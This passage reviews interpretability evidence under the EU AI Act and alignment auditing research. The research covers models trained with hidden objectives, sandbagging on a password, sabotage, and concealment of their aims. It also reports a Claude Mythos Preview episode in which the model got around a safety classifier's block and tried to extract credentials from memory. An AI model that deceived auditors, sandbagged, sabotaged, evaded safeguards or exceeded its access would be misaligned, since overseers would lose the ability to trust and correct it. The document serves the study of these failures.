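Claims about a model's internal mechanism can also appear in legally required documents. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those for screening job applicants, to document how the systems work. A circuit is a claim about which parts of a network produce a behaviour, so it seems suitable as evidence. The documentation needs a single account, but analysts who study the same model with the same tool can find different circuits.

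### What the AI Act requires

Article 11 of the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), covers technical documentation, and the fourth annex lists what the documentation must contain. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV*, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must describe the system's "general logic", the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system is designed to optimise for, and the relevance of its parameters. The provider must also report the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks, and assess what technical measures would help users interpret its outputs.

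The list does not mention circuits or any other interpretability evidence. A provider could describe a system's general logic by explaining its architecture, training and tests. Circuits are therefore one possible source of evidence, and a provider who uses them has to show that they are reliable.

Article 86 concerns individual decisions and binds the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If a bank refuses someone a loan on the basis of a high-risk system's output, that person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A circuit for a general task would not explain why the bank refused that applicant.

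The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the documentation duty but left both texts unchanged. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

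Article 86 was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendment did not move the Act's general application date, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a data policy think tank. But it did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right in Article 86 before December 2027.

### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

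In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) built a pipeline that finds the components most important to a behaviour and explains them in writing, using either templates or a language model. In a later experiment, published in August 2026, he asked whether circuit evidence would be dependable enough for Annex IV, that is, whether two competent analysts who chose different but defensible settings would write the same statement about the same system.

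He used GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, and the task from the mango sentence in the previous section, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. Researchers call this task indirect object identification and often use it to test methods for finding circuits.

For the experiment, he first listed seven choices that an analyst has to make, including the search objective, the metric for judging a circuit and the random seed, and allowed only options he could find in published implementations. He then combined the options into 15,840 complete sets of choices, called specifications, and registered this plan before the main run. Next, a fixed computer program turned each circuit into a structured statement about properties such as the circuit's size and whether it lies mainly in early or late layers. The program always gave the same statement for the same circuit, which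 a language model could not have guaranteed. Finally, he compared the statements from the 7,561 specifications that produced one and discarded the other 52.3% of specifications.

Social scientists call this design a multiverse analysis. Researchers list the decisions in a study, find defensible alternatives for each, remove combinations that make no sense, and repeat the analysis for all the rest (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Making Uncertainty Visible*). One published study reported that hurricanes with feminine names did more damage than those with masculine names, but the result did not hold up in a multiverse analysis.

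Other results hold up when the analysis choices change. Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study which found that media outlets report more on China if their country trades more with it. They tried 144 combinations of six decisions, and the estimated effect was positive in every one, although in some the margin of uncertainty included zero. They also recommend reporting the combinations for which the computation fails, because published papers usually omit them.

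### Flip rate and modal share

The experiment on GPT-2 used two measures of agreement. The flip rate is the share of pairs of specifications that give different statements, and the modal share is the share of specifications that give the most common statement. Suppose ten analysts study a model, and five place a behaviour in the early layers, three in the late layers and two in the middle. The modal share is 5/10, or 50%. Ten analysts form 45 pairs, of which 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 agree and 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%.

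For GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2% and the modal share 41.1%. The two most common statements contradicted each other, since one placed the circuit in early layers and the other in late layers. The second most common statement must account for roughly 17% to 32% of specifications. We can infer this range from the chance that two specifications agree, which is about 1 − 0.732 = 0.268 and equals the sum of the squared shares of all the statements. The most common statement contributes 0.411 × 0.411 = 0.169, and the others can contribute the remaining 0.099 only if the second's share is in that range.

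Under the filing criterion proposed with the experiment, a provider chooses a tolerance α and may file a statement if the statement's modal share is at least 1 − α. With α at 5%, at least 95% of the specifications have to give the same statement. The GPT-2 statement would pass only with a tolerance of 59% or more. The provider would also have to justify every option with a citation, publish the program that writes the statements, and report the flip rate and how many specifications failed under each option.

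This proposal is attractive mainly because regulators would not have to decide which settings are correct, only see how much the conclusion depends on them. Prescribing a single setting, though simpler, would not have solved the problem here. Fixing the most influential one, the metric for judging a circuit, still left a flip rate of 59.4%.

### How much of the disagreement comes from size

Much of the flip rate comes from differences in circuit size. A rule fixed in advance set the size for each specification, and sizes ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A third of the statements described circuits of 10 connections, and more than a quarter described circuits of 10,000. Comparing only circuits of equal size and removing size from the statement lowered the flip rate to 27.1%.

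The 27.1% average combines two very different groups. Every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement, so these sizes contributed no flips. At each smaller size, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%, and the published counts imply a combined rate of about 45% for pairs of equal-sized circuits with up to 2,000 connections. A provider who files a small circuit therefore has much less reason for confidence than the average implies.

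Chance alone does not explain the remaining agreement. He also drew random circuits of the same sizes as the discovered ones. When he compared circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 42.3% for the random circuits and 27.5% for the discovered ones. The discovered circuits were clearly more stable up to 200 connections but less stable between 500 and 2,000. A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 components of the network and always yields the same statement, so the comparison at those sizes is a poor measure of the discovered circuits' quality.

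Size also affects the median overlap between circuits, which is 4%. Overlap here is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number of distinct connections across both. Two circuits of 50 connections that share four have an overlap of 4/96, or about 4%. But a circuit of 10 connections cannot overlap by more than 0.1% with one of 10,000, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. Given the number of circuits at each size, size alone keeps the overlap at or below 4% in about 47% of pairs. The median would therefore have been low even if small circuits were usually parts of larger ones.

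The experiment has other limits. One person ran it, on one small model and one task, and more than half of the specifications produced no statement. The discarded specifications were spread unevenly across metrics, so some metrics have more weight in the results than others. One of the seven search objectives did not run on the software library's own standard example. A replication on Pythia 160M with 924 combinations of settings is registered, but he had not run it when he published the results.

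### Different circuits, same computation

Disagreement about circuits would matter less if the circuits all did the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found evidence of this on a simpler task. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, sequences such as A B C D … A B C, which the model should continue with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, and added a mixed control. They searched for a circuit three times per model in each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

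The circuits were less specialised than they looked, a mismatch the team calls phantom specialization. Different bands gave different connections, and circuits for rare tokens were larger, but connections that the search had found for only one band also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits that did the same computation.

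Their tests can detect real differences of this kind. The team trained small networks to follow one rule after one cue and a different rule after another, confirmed that the rules used different components, and found that their method separated the two. On the copying task, however, the smallest accuracy difference the tests could reliably detect was about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The team also did not look for specialisation among features inside a component.

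If the same holds for GPT-2, the analyst who reports early layers and the one who reports late layers may have found different parts of one mechanism with spare capacity. Each would be right that their circuit can produce the behaviour, but wrong to add that the behaviour depends on those layers alone. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. An analyst would do this before writing any statement about the circuit.

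The team also found that a common way of testing circuits makes them look better than they are, because it keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those that the search rejected. Circuits scored up to 85 percentage points higher on this test than when the team kept only the selected connections. A provider who files an accuracy figure for a circuit should therefore state which connections were active during the test.

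The GPT-2 experiment tested whether its own circuits were interchangeable, using the same measures of agreement. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. He concludes that the circuits differ in what they do as well as in how they look.

This reply is weaker than the figure makes it look. Accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%. If a correct answer means preferring the right name to the wrong one, the smallest circuits were hardly better than guessing, and two circuits that guess will agree only by chance. Such circuits would be poor evidence, yet they supplied a third of the statements. Two circuits that were each right 95% of the time and made mistakes independently would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of examples, with a kappa of 0. A low kappa between circuits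 this accurate shows that their few mistakes fall mostly on different examples, but it doesn't show that they reach their correct answers in different ways.

The two experiments also differ in that Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search with one method on different inputs, while the GPT-2 experiment changed the method. Different methods may find circuits that really differ even if repeated runs of one method do not. To settle whether the GPT-2 circuits really differ, someone could take only those that do the task well and test whether the internal values of one can replace those of another.

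### More than one valid explanation

A behaviour may have more than one explanation that meets interpretability researchers' own standards. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Méloux and colleagues on toy networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits, interpretations and matches between algorithm and network passed the usual tests.

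For example, a network that reports whether exactly one of A and B is true might check that at least one is true and that they are not both true, or it might check for A without B and then for B without A. Both procedures give the same output for every input, so the outputs cannot show which one the network uses. Examining the network's internals helps only if the evidence favours one procedure, and in the toy networks it often supported several.

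In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined the problem in pretrained language models with about 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. The main experiment used three of these models and two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question, in this example one whose answer was "Simba". The model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar", and the same kind of switch happened in 28 of 32 cases. Overwriting 12 random neurons never caused the switch.

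Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. A few neurons were usually enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. A provider who wrote "these neurons determine the answer" in a filing would be describing one intervention that works, but others might work equally well. Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident and 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, although the confidence cutoff was chosen after the results were known.

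Another experiment by Yavuz shows a limitation of the usual causal test. On questions about capital cities, switching off 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. But the selected neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, and replacing those activations with ones from a different capital question changed almost nothing. The model's preference depended partly on these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. An analyst who used only random neurons for comparison could have reported them in a filing as the mechanism for recalling capitals.

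The causal test proposed in the previous section therefore needs a second comparison, in which the analyst replaces the activations with those from a similar input with different content. These results come from one researcher and at most 11 two-step questions per model. The search covered only subsets of 12 preselected neurons, so the models may contain other alternatives that it could not find.

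### The three rules applied to a filing

In earlier cases each method gave a yes-or-no answer, but here each analysis gives one of several statements. The rules still apply if we treat each statement as a separate claim that an analysis either supports or does not.

Under the conjunctive rule, the provider would file nothing, because no statement has the support of all 7,561 specifications. Even a small panel of analysts would rarely agree. Two analysts who picked specifications at random would write the same statement 27% of the time, and the published shares imply that three would do so only about 9% or 10% of the time. The rule prevents unsupported statements, but Annex IV still requires a description of the system, so the provider would need another kind of evidence.

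Under the disjunctive rule, the provider would file every statement that at least one specification supports, including both "early layers" and "late layers". That filing would be useless as a description, but it would show the disagreement. A provider who runs one analysis and files the result also relies on a single supporting specification, but that filing doesn't show the disagreement. It would look the same whether an honest analyst tried one setting or a dishonest one tried a hundred and picked the most convenient.

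The share criterion is a better rule than either of these, but its result depends on who declares the panel. In the example of the ten analysts, if the provider adds ten variants of the analyses that favour early layers, and all ten also favour early layers, the modal share rises from 50% to 75% and the flip rate falls from 69% to 43%, with no new information about the model. For the same reason, the measured 73.2% could rise or fall if the experiment included the defensible options that its software lacks. The experiment's author believes the figure is a lower bound because those options are missing, but it is not necessarily one.

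A provider could also narrow the panel to circuits with at least 5,000 connections. All 2,692 remaining specifications would then agree, and the statement would pass at any tolerance. The provider could justify this by arguing that larger circuits reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately. But random circuits of those sizes also always agree with one another, so perfect agreement would be very little evidence of what the model has learned. The criterion therefore also needs the random baseline from the previous section, here using random circuits of the same size.

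Linde and colleagues recognise that choosing which decisions to vary in a panel gives researchers another way to influence the result, so they recommend registering the choice beforehand. This may not be enough for a regulatory filing, because a provider can run private trials before registering anything. It would be safer for a standards body or regulator to set the panel. Under the amended Act, the EU's AI Office can order companies under its direct supervision to give it access to their systems and explain them, and it can appoint independent experts. It could therefore have outsiders repeat an analysis with settings that the provider did not choose.

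Providers can also fairly object that the criterion gives every specification equal weight, although some methods find circuits better than others. Several poor analyses should not outweigh a good one. A regulator could give more weight to methods that perform well on models whose circuits are already known, but someone would then have to judge the methods, which the criterion was designed to avoid.

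The analyses also fail the robustness rule, even when most of them agree, because they all use one software library and can share its faults. Since Annex IV does not require circuits, a provider whose statement fails the criterion can leave it out and describe the system's general logic another way. A provider who still wants to include the circuit could claim only that this set of connections reproduced the behaviour with the stated accuracy under the named settings.

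## Audits of models with planted objectives

Whoever decides whether to release a model will still want to know if it has a hidden objective, even if the provider leaves a disputed circuit out of a filing. Researchers estimate how often a search would find such an objective by running auditing games, in which one team plants an objective in a test model and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

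### A hidden aim of pleasing reward models

Later researchers have reused the model from a game described in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second model that scores responses to imitate human judges. Anthropic's team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents that presented these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. These behaviours were connected only by the information about reward models it had learned, so the team concluded that its objective was to get high scores from reward models. They also trained it never to admit this objective.

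Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Only three could search a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers gave each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and which other behaviours had the same cause.

The three teams with training data succeeded and the fourth failed. One clue was that the model rated its own sycophancy 8.5 out of 10. Another was that when auditors started its answer with what looked like private notes, it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. The breakthrough was finding the few training documents about the 52 errors, because a team could then read the list or ask the model about them. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model sentences like "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors",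 looked through the SAE features that were active, and found one for reward-model errors.

Anthropic later studied auditing techniques without blinding and found that a much simpler method worked as well as this apparent way of reading the model's hidden knowledge. Semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, found the same documents from the same sentence. SAEs did better when the starting point was an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate. Searching with the recipe found only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote it included some for reward-model errors. The researchers switched those features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Another technique, which needed no access to the model's internals, was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation as well as its own. The model's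 training in secrecy had not covered the user's role, and in that role it sometimes asked about the hidden objective.

Four teams are too few to establish a success rate. For three successes out of four, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%, and even that applies only to similar teams auditing this one model. The value of training data is also uncertain. Even if access made no difference, the one team that failed would have had a one in four chance of being the team without it. The game also doesn't measure false alarms, because the organisers included no harmless model. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and says its work doesn't yet show whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

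### The same objective without the training data

There may be no documents that explain a real hidden objective, so in 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether auditors could find the reward-model objective from a model's activations alone. Their target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same objective. The auditors were AI agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team chose because that model had no knowledge of the earlier game. The agents had different combinations of chat access to the target, an SAE, a search tool for training data, and the team's verbalizer, a natural language autoencoder.

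To win, an agent had to show that the model had learned that its behaviours exploited documented errors in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15% of the time with the verbalizer and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the verbalizer over the response, and read descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases.

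SAEs did not reliably help in any combination. They had features for individual behaviours, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected those behaviours. The team had trained both the SAE and the verbalizer on general text that did not include the planted documents. In an earlier experiment they cite, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the planted documents and failed with one that wasn't. As with refusal, an SAE may lack a concept that its training text did not cover.

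The success rate may also overstate how often an auditor would find an objective nobody knows about. The verbalizer read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where other researchers had already found a feature for reward-model errors. An auditor facing an unknown objective would have no such finding to guide the choice of layer. Verbalizers trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model named some of its biases but never mentioned reward models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduce this problem in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* with verbalizers that use several layers and positions at once, which improved results on their auditing tasks. They also found that extended training can make a verbalizer worse at some of these tasks, so an auditor can't assume that more training makes it more sensitive.

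However, an agent could notice chocolate in every recipe and still fail because it had not explained the cause. An auditor who noticed this should report unexplained behaviour rather than clear the model. The low success rates therefore probably understate how often such an audit would raise some alarm.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Both games used a single objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and undue praise for Anthropic researchers. For each behaviour, they trained one version of Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing it and another on conversations demonstrating it. They then trained two copies of each version to resist confessing. One copy learned to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the other received stronger training that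 also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had one additional tool. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The team ran every configuration 16 times on each model.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all used a helper model to write many varied prompts. The best had the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which raised success to 58.0%. The second had the target write the user's messages (53.2%), and the third forced the target to begin its answers with particular words (51.6%). Without the helper model, the same three techniques were no better than chat alone.

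Tools that read or alter a model's internals helped or hurt depending on how the target had been trained. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five tools of this kind raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. Average success was lowest, at 22.2%, on models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points there.

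How much internal tools help depends on the behaviour. In one group of models, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs using chat, 8 using an SAE, 14 using an activation oracle, and 15 using either of two helper-model tools. But no internal tool helped it find the undue praise for Anthropic researchers. When the agent had the target write user messages, the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic, and this clue led the agent to the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on some models.

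### When a tool's evidence doesn't help the auditor

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

The agent often neglected a useful tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never tried it.

Other tools misled the agent. One shifted the target model's activations towards honesty, but the altered model often produced false confessions. The agent investigated these, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

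The agent also failed to turn clues into the right hypothesis. In models that faked solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the test answers, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

This gap complicates the earlier calculations for the disjunctive rule, in which adding a method can never lower a panel's sensitivity. In AuditBench, adding a tool sometimes did lower sensitivity, because a single agent spent part of its limited budget on the new tool. For example, agents that could read transcripts from Petri, a program that tests models in long simulated conversations, found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. But they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for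 chat alone. If an auditor ran both kinds of agent separately and accepted a correct discovery from either, the expected success rates would be at least 41 in 64 for deference and 60 in 64 for animal welfare. Each method on a disjunctive panel should therefore have its own budget.

AuditBench can't measure how often such an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and the agent must always give ten guesses, so it can't answer that there is no hidden behaviour.

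### Audits that include harmless models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both harmless models and models that sandbag, or hide their abilities during a test. A red team trained two models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and trained three harmless models to have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. Auditors spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompting and deception probes. They flagged all three harmless models and only one of the two sandbaggers, so they classified one of the five models correctly.

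A probe had correctly detected deception in one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also triggered probes on harmless models, and the auditors couldn't tell which detections were correct. In a second phase, they could train the models on correct answers to the test questions. They then identified the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, no better than if they had flagged every model.

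Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It also improved some harmless models, so it was less useful for telling sandbaggers from harmless models. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging. This seems sensible, because a developer who only wants an accurate measure of a model's abilities doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging.

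Auditors did much better when the models did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and compared them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a human auditor then classified all five models correctly within two hours. With only five models, the exact 95% intervals are wide, at 29% to 100% for sensitivity and 0% to 84% for the false-alarm rate.

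The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always noted sabotage by the other two, but this evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The human found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

### What a failed search is worth

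Let p be the prior probability that a model has a hidden objective, s the search's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

p × (1 − s) / [p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × (1 − f)].

Suppose that p is 10% and f is zero, which favours the auditor. For a sensitivity of 0.15, at the top of the range for agents with a natural language autoencoder, the result is

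0.1 × 0.85 / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) = 0.085 / 0.985 ≈ 8.6%.

The failed search has barely changed the probability. The table shows the same calculation for other results, with each success rate treated as if it were the sensitivity for an unknown objective.

| Search that found nothing | Sensitivity | Remaining probability |
|---|---|---|
| Agents without training data or a natural language autoencoder | 0.03 | 9.7% |
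| The same agents with a natural language autoencoder | 0.15 | 8.6% |
| AuditBench, hardest models, average over tools | 0.22 | 8.0% |
| AuditBench, best tool, all models | 0.58 | 4.5% |
| Human teams in the 2025 game | 0.75 | 2.7% |
| AuditBench, best tool, easiest models | 0.87 | 1.5% |

The 2.7% for the human teams is very uncertain. Across the confidence interval for sensitivity, the remaining probability ranges from less than 0.1% to 8.2%. An estimate from ten cases is not much more precise. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. The confidence interval for that agent's sensitivity is 35% to 93%, which gives a remaining probability between 0.7% and 6.8%.

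False alarms weaken a clearance further. With a sensitivity of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, the probability that a cleared model is harmful is 3.8%, compared with 2.7% if there were no false alarms. If harmless models set off the search as often as harmful ones do, finding nothing is no evidence that a model is harmless.

An auditor could repeat a weak search many times. If each attempt independently had a 15% chance of finding a hidden objective, ten attempts would have an 80% chance of finding it, and ten failures would reduce the probability that one exists to 2.1%. But attempts to find an unknown objective may not be independent. If the method finds a fifth of hidden objectives in 75% of attempts and can never find the rest, it still succeeds in 15% of attempts on average. Ten attempts then have only a 20% chance of success, and after ten failures the probability of a hidden objective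 is still 8.2%. The large differences between behaviours in AuditBench make a case like the second plausible.

### Planted and natural objectives

These sensitivities apply to a real audit only if planted objectives are about as hard to find as natural ones. *AuditBench* cites evidence that training on a narrow subject changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model, which would make planted objectives easier to find than natural ones.

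*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tests how much the training method affects how easy a model is to interpret. The researchers planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that different versions of a model showed the habit about equally often. Some versions were still far easier to interpret than others. Changing the order of the training data made little difference in the one family of models they tested this way, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the gaps.

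In the most realistic method, the researchers added the habit to the data for one of the original model's normal training stages. Activation oracles exposed the habit in only 10.8% of tests on these models. The researchers also trained fresh models to imitate the responses of models that already had a habit. On average, oracles exposed it in 16.3% of tests on the imitators, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained models. If those rates were sensitivities, a search that found nothing would reduce a 10% prior probability of a habit to 8.5% for an imitator and 6.1% for a directly trained model. The best results generally required comparing a model with a version that lacked the habit, which an auditor of a real model may not have.

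Planted objectives can also be harder to find than natural ones. Developers often train test models to resist confessing their objectives, but a model that develops an objective naturally may not have had this training. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that developed sandbagging on its own might reason about it in writing, where an auditor could read it, although the model might also adapt to the audit.

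Training a habit into a model can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) retested 19 of the models with harmless habits using the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they would predict. The lens revealed habits more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A method may therefore look less sensitive when tested on a damaged model than it would on a healthy one.

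*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Nobody knows whether tests on planted behaviours overstate or understate a tool's sensitivity to natural ones, so an auditor who wants to clear a model should measure sensitivity with several ways of planting objectives and rely on the lowest figure.

### Why discoveries and clearances need different rules

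If we treat the four teams in the 2025 game as a panel, the conjunctive rule would give no finding, because one team failed, while the disjunctive rule and a majority vote would both give the correct one. But an auditor would not need a vote, because once one team has found the documents about reward-model errors, anyone can read them and test whether the model exploits listed errors that nobody had yet noticed. If it does, the fourth team's failure is no reason to doubt the finding.

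The saboteurs are a similar case. The automated agent averaged scores over thousands of conversations and so lost evidence that could be found in a single one. One of the models wrote in its reasoning of a "hidden goal" to sabotage Anthropic. The disjunctive rule works well for behaviour this rare and explicit, provided somebody reads the conversation before reporting a finding.

In the sandbagging game, the auditor has no dependable way to check an alarm from a deception probe. The alarm does not reveal a document or an act of sabotage that the auditor can examine, and distracting habits also set it off. Such an alarm is useful only for screening until the auditor has confirmed it some other way.

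When an audit clears a model, there is no finding to verify. The conclusion depends on how likely all the methods together were to miss a hidden objective. Auditors can't work this out from each method's sensitivity, because several methods may miss the same objectives and the auditors themselves may overlook good evidence or waste time on bad evidence. They therefore have to test the complete procedure on models with planted objectives and on harmless ones, using the same tools, auditors and time limits as in the real audit.

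Establishing a panel's sensitivity would take more test models than most of these auditing games used. If a panel has no false alarms, it needs a sensitivity of about 91% for a negative result to lower the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 1%. Even if the panel caught every planted objective in testing, the auditor would need 32 independent cases to be 95% confident that its sensitivity was at least 91%. The 56 models in AuditBench don't provide 32 independent cases, because they share 14 behaviours and one base model.

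## The audit of Claude Mythos Preview

When a developer audits a model before release, nobody has planted an objective in it, so nobody knows what the audit should find. This was true of Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic published the model's system card, which reports the model's abilities and safety tests and includes a part on its internals. Anthropic did the work on internals using early versions of the model, and warns that the behaviour it describes may not be fully typical of the final version.

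### The panel and its standard of evidence

The team used five kinds of tool:

- SAE features, from a dictionary for one layer about two thirds of the way through the model.
- Emotion vectors, which are directions that the team found by comparing activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions.
- Persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as caution, found by prompting models to act with different personalities.
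- An activation verbalizer, which describes single activations in words.
- Steering, which means adding one of these directions to the model's activations while it writes.

Only steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour. The other tools show what information the activations contain.

Anthropic states no general rule for combining the results. Its closest remark to one concerns the verbalizer, which can invent details. If the verbalizer consistently mentions a concept, especially at several positions in the text, Anthropic regards this as "solid evidence that this concept is represented in the model activations". This is the disjunctive rule, under which one method can support a finding by itself, with the added condition that the concept comes up repeatedly. It supports only the claim that the activations contain the concept.

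### Monitoring transcripts during training

The team also used SAE features to search training transcripts for worrying behaviour. They started with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). For each concept, a program wrote pairs of texts with and without it, and the team picked features that distinguished the two. This method is better than the one DeLeeuw and colleagues used, which was to search feature labels for the word "deception". The team later added other features that had stood out in individual transcripts.

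At intervals during training, the team sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. A program built on Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts. The team removed groups in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. They filtered the rest for concerning behaviour and read the worst groups themselves.

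With a threshold at the 99th percentile, each feature flags about 1% of transcripts like those in the calibration set, whatever they contain. A flag therefore does not mean that anything is wrong, and false alarms add up as the number of features grows. The later steps remove most of these false alarms, but each step can also discard a real problem, and Anthropic gives no estimate of how often that happens. The threshold is also relative to the calibration set, so if a bad behaviour were common there, typical examples of it would not be flagged.

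In one flagged episode, the model had to delete some files as part of a code change, but a bug left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it was considering this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic describes the model as ignoring an implied restriction "which the model internally represents as morally wrong", and worries that training on such episodes could teach it to ignore other restrictions.

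The evidence supports a weaker claim, that a feature associated with guilt was active. Anthropic makes this distinction in another case, where a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model agreed with the block, then planned a workaround that left the user to add the flag. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbalizer's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. For the emptied files, it reports no verbalizer descriptions that might have led to the same correction.

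### Features that both promote and inhibit an act

Even a correctly labelled feature may not show what the model is about to do. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the signing credentials. It searched the file system for them and finally tried to extract them from a running program's memory. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active, and the verbalizer described an attempt to extract secrets. Neither tool gave Anthropic clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong, but both indicated some awareness that the actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary.

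The team then steered the "unsafe and risky code" feature. When they lowered it, the model stopped searching for credentials and worked on the task by ordinary means. When they raised it moderately, the model also searched less, but this time because it called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad action more likely, and refusal became the main response only at higher strengths.

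Anthropic's explanation is that such a feature carries both the idea of a forbidden act and a negative connotation, so a small increase can bring the act to mind and a large one can trigger a refusal. As evidence, it notes that the ten emotion vectors most similar to this feature were all negative and intense, such as "disgusted". This is weak support, because the highest cosine similarities were only 0.13, an angle of about 83 degrees.

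An auditor who only lowered the feature would report that it promotes credential hunting, and one who only raised it would report that it prevents credential hunting. Both conclusions would have passed a causal test. A causal claim about a feature must therefore specify the direction and strength of the intervention and the setting. An alarm based on the feature's activity does not show whether the model is about to steal a credential or refuse to.

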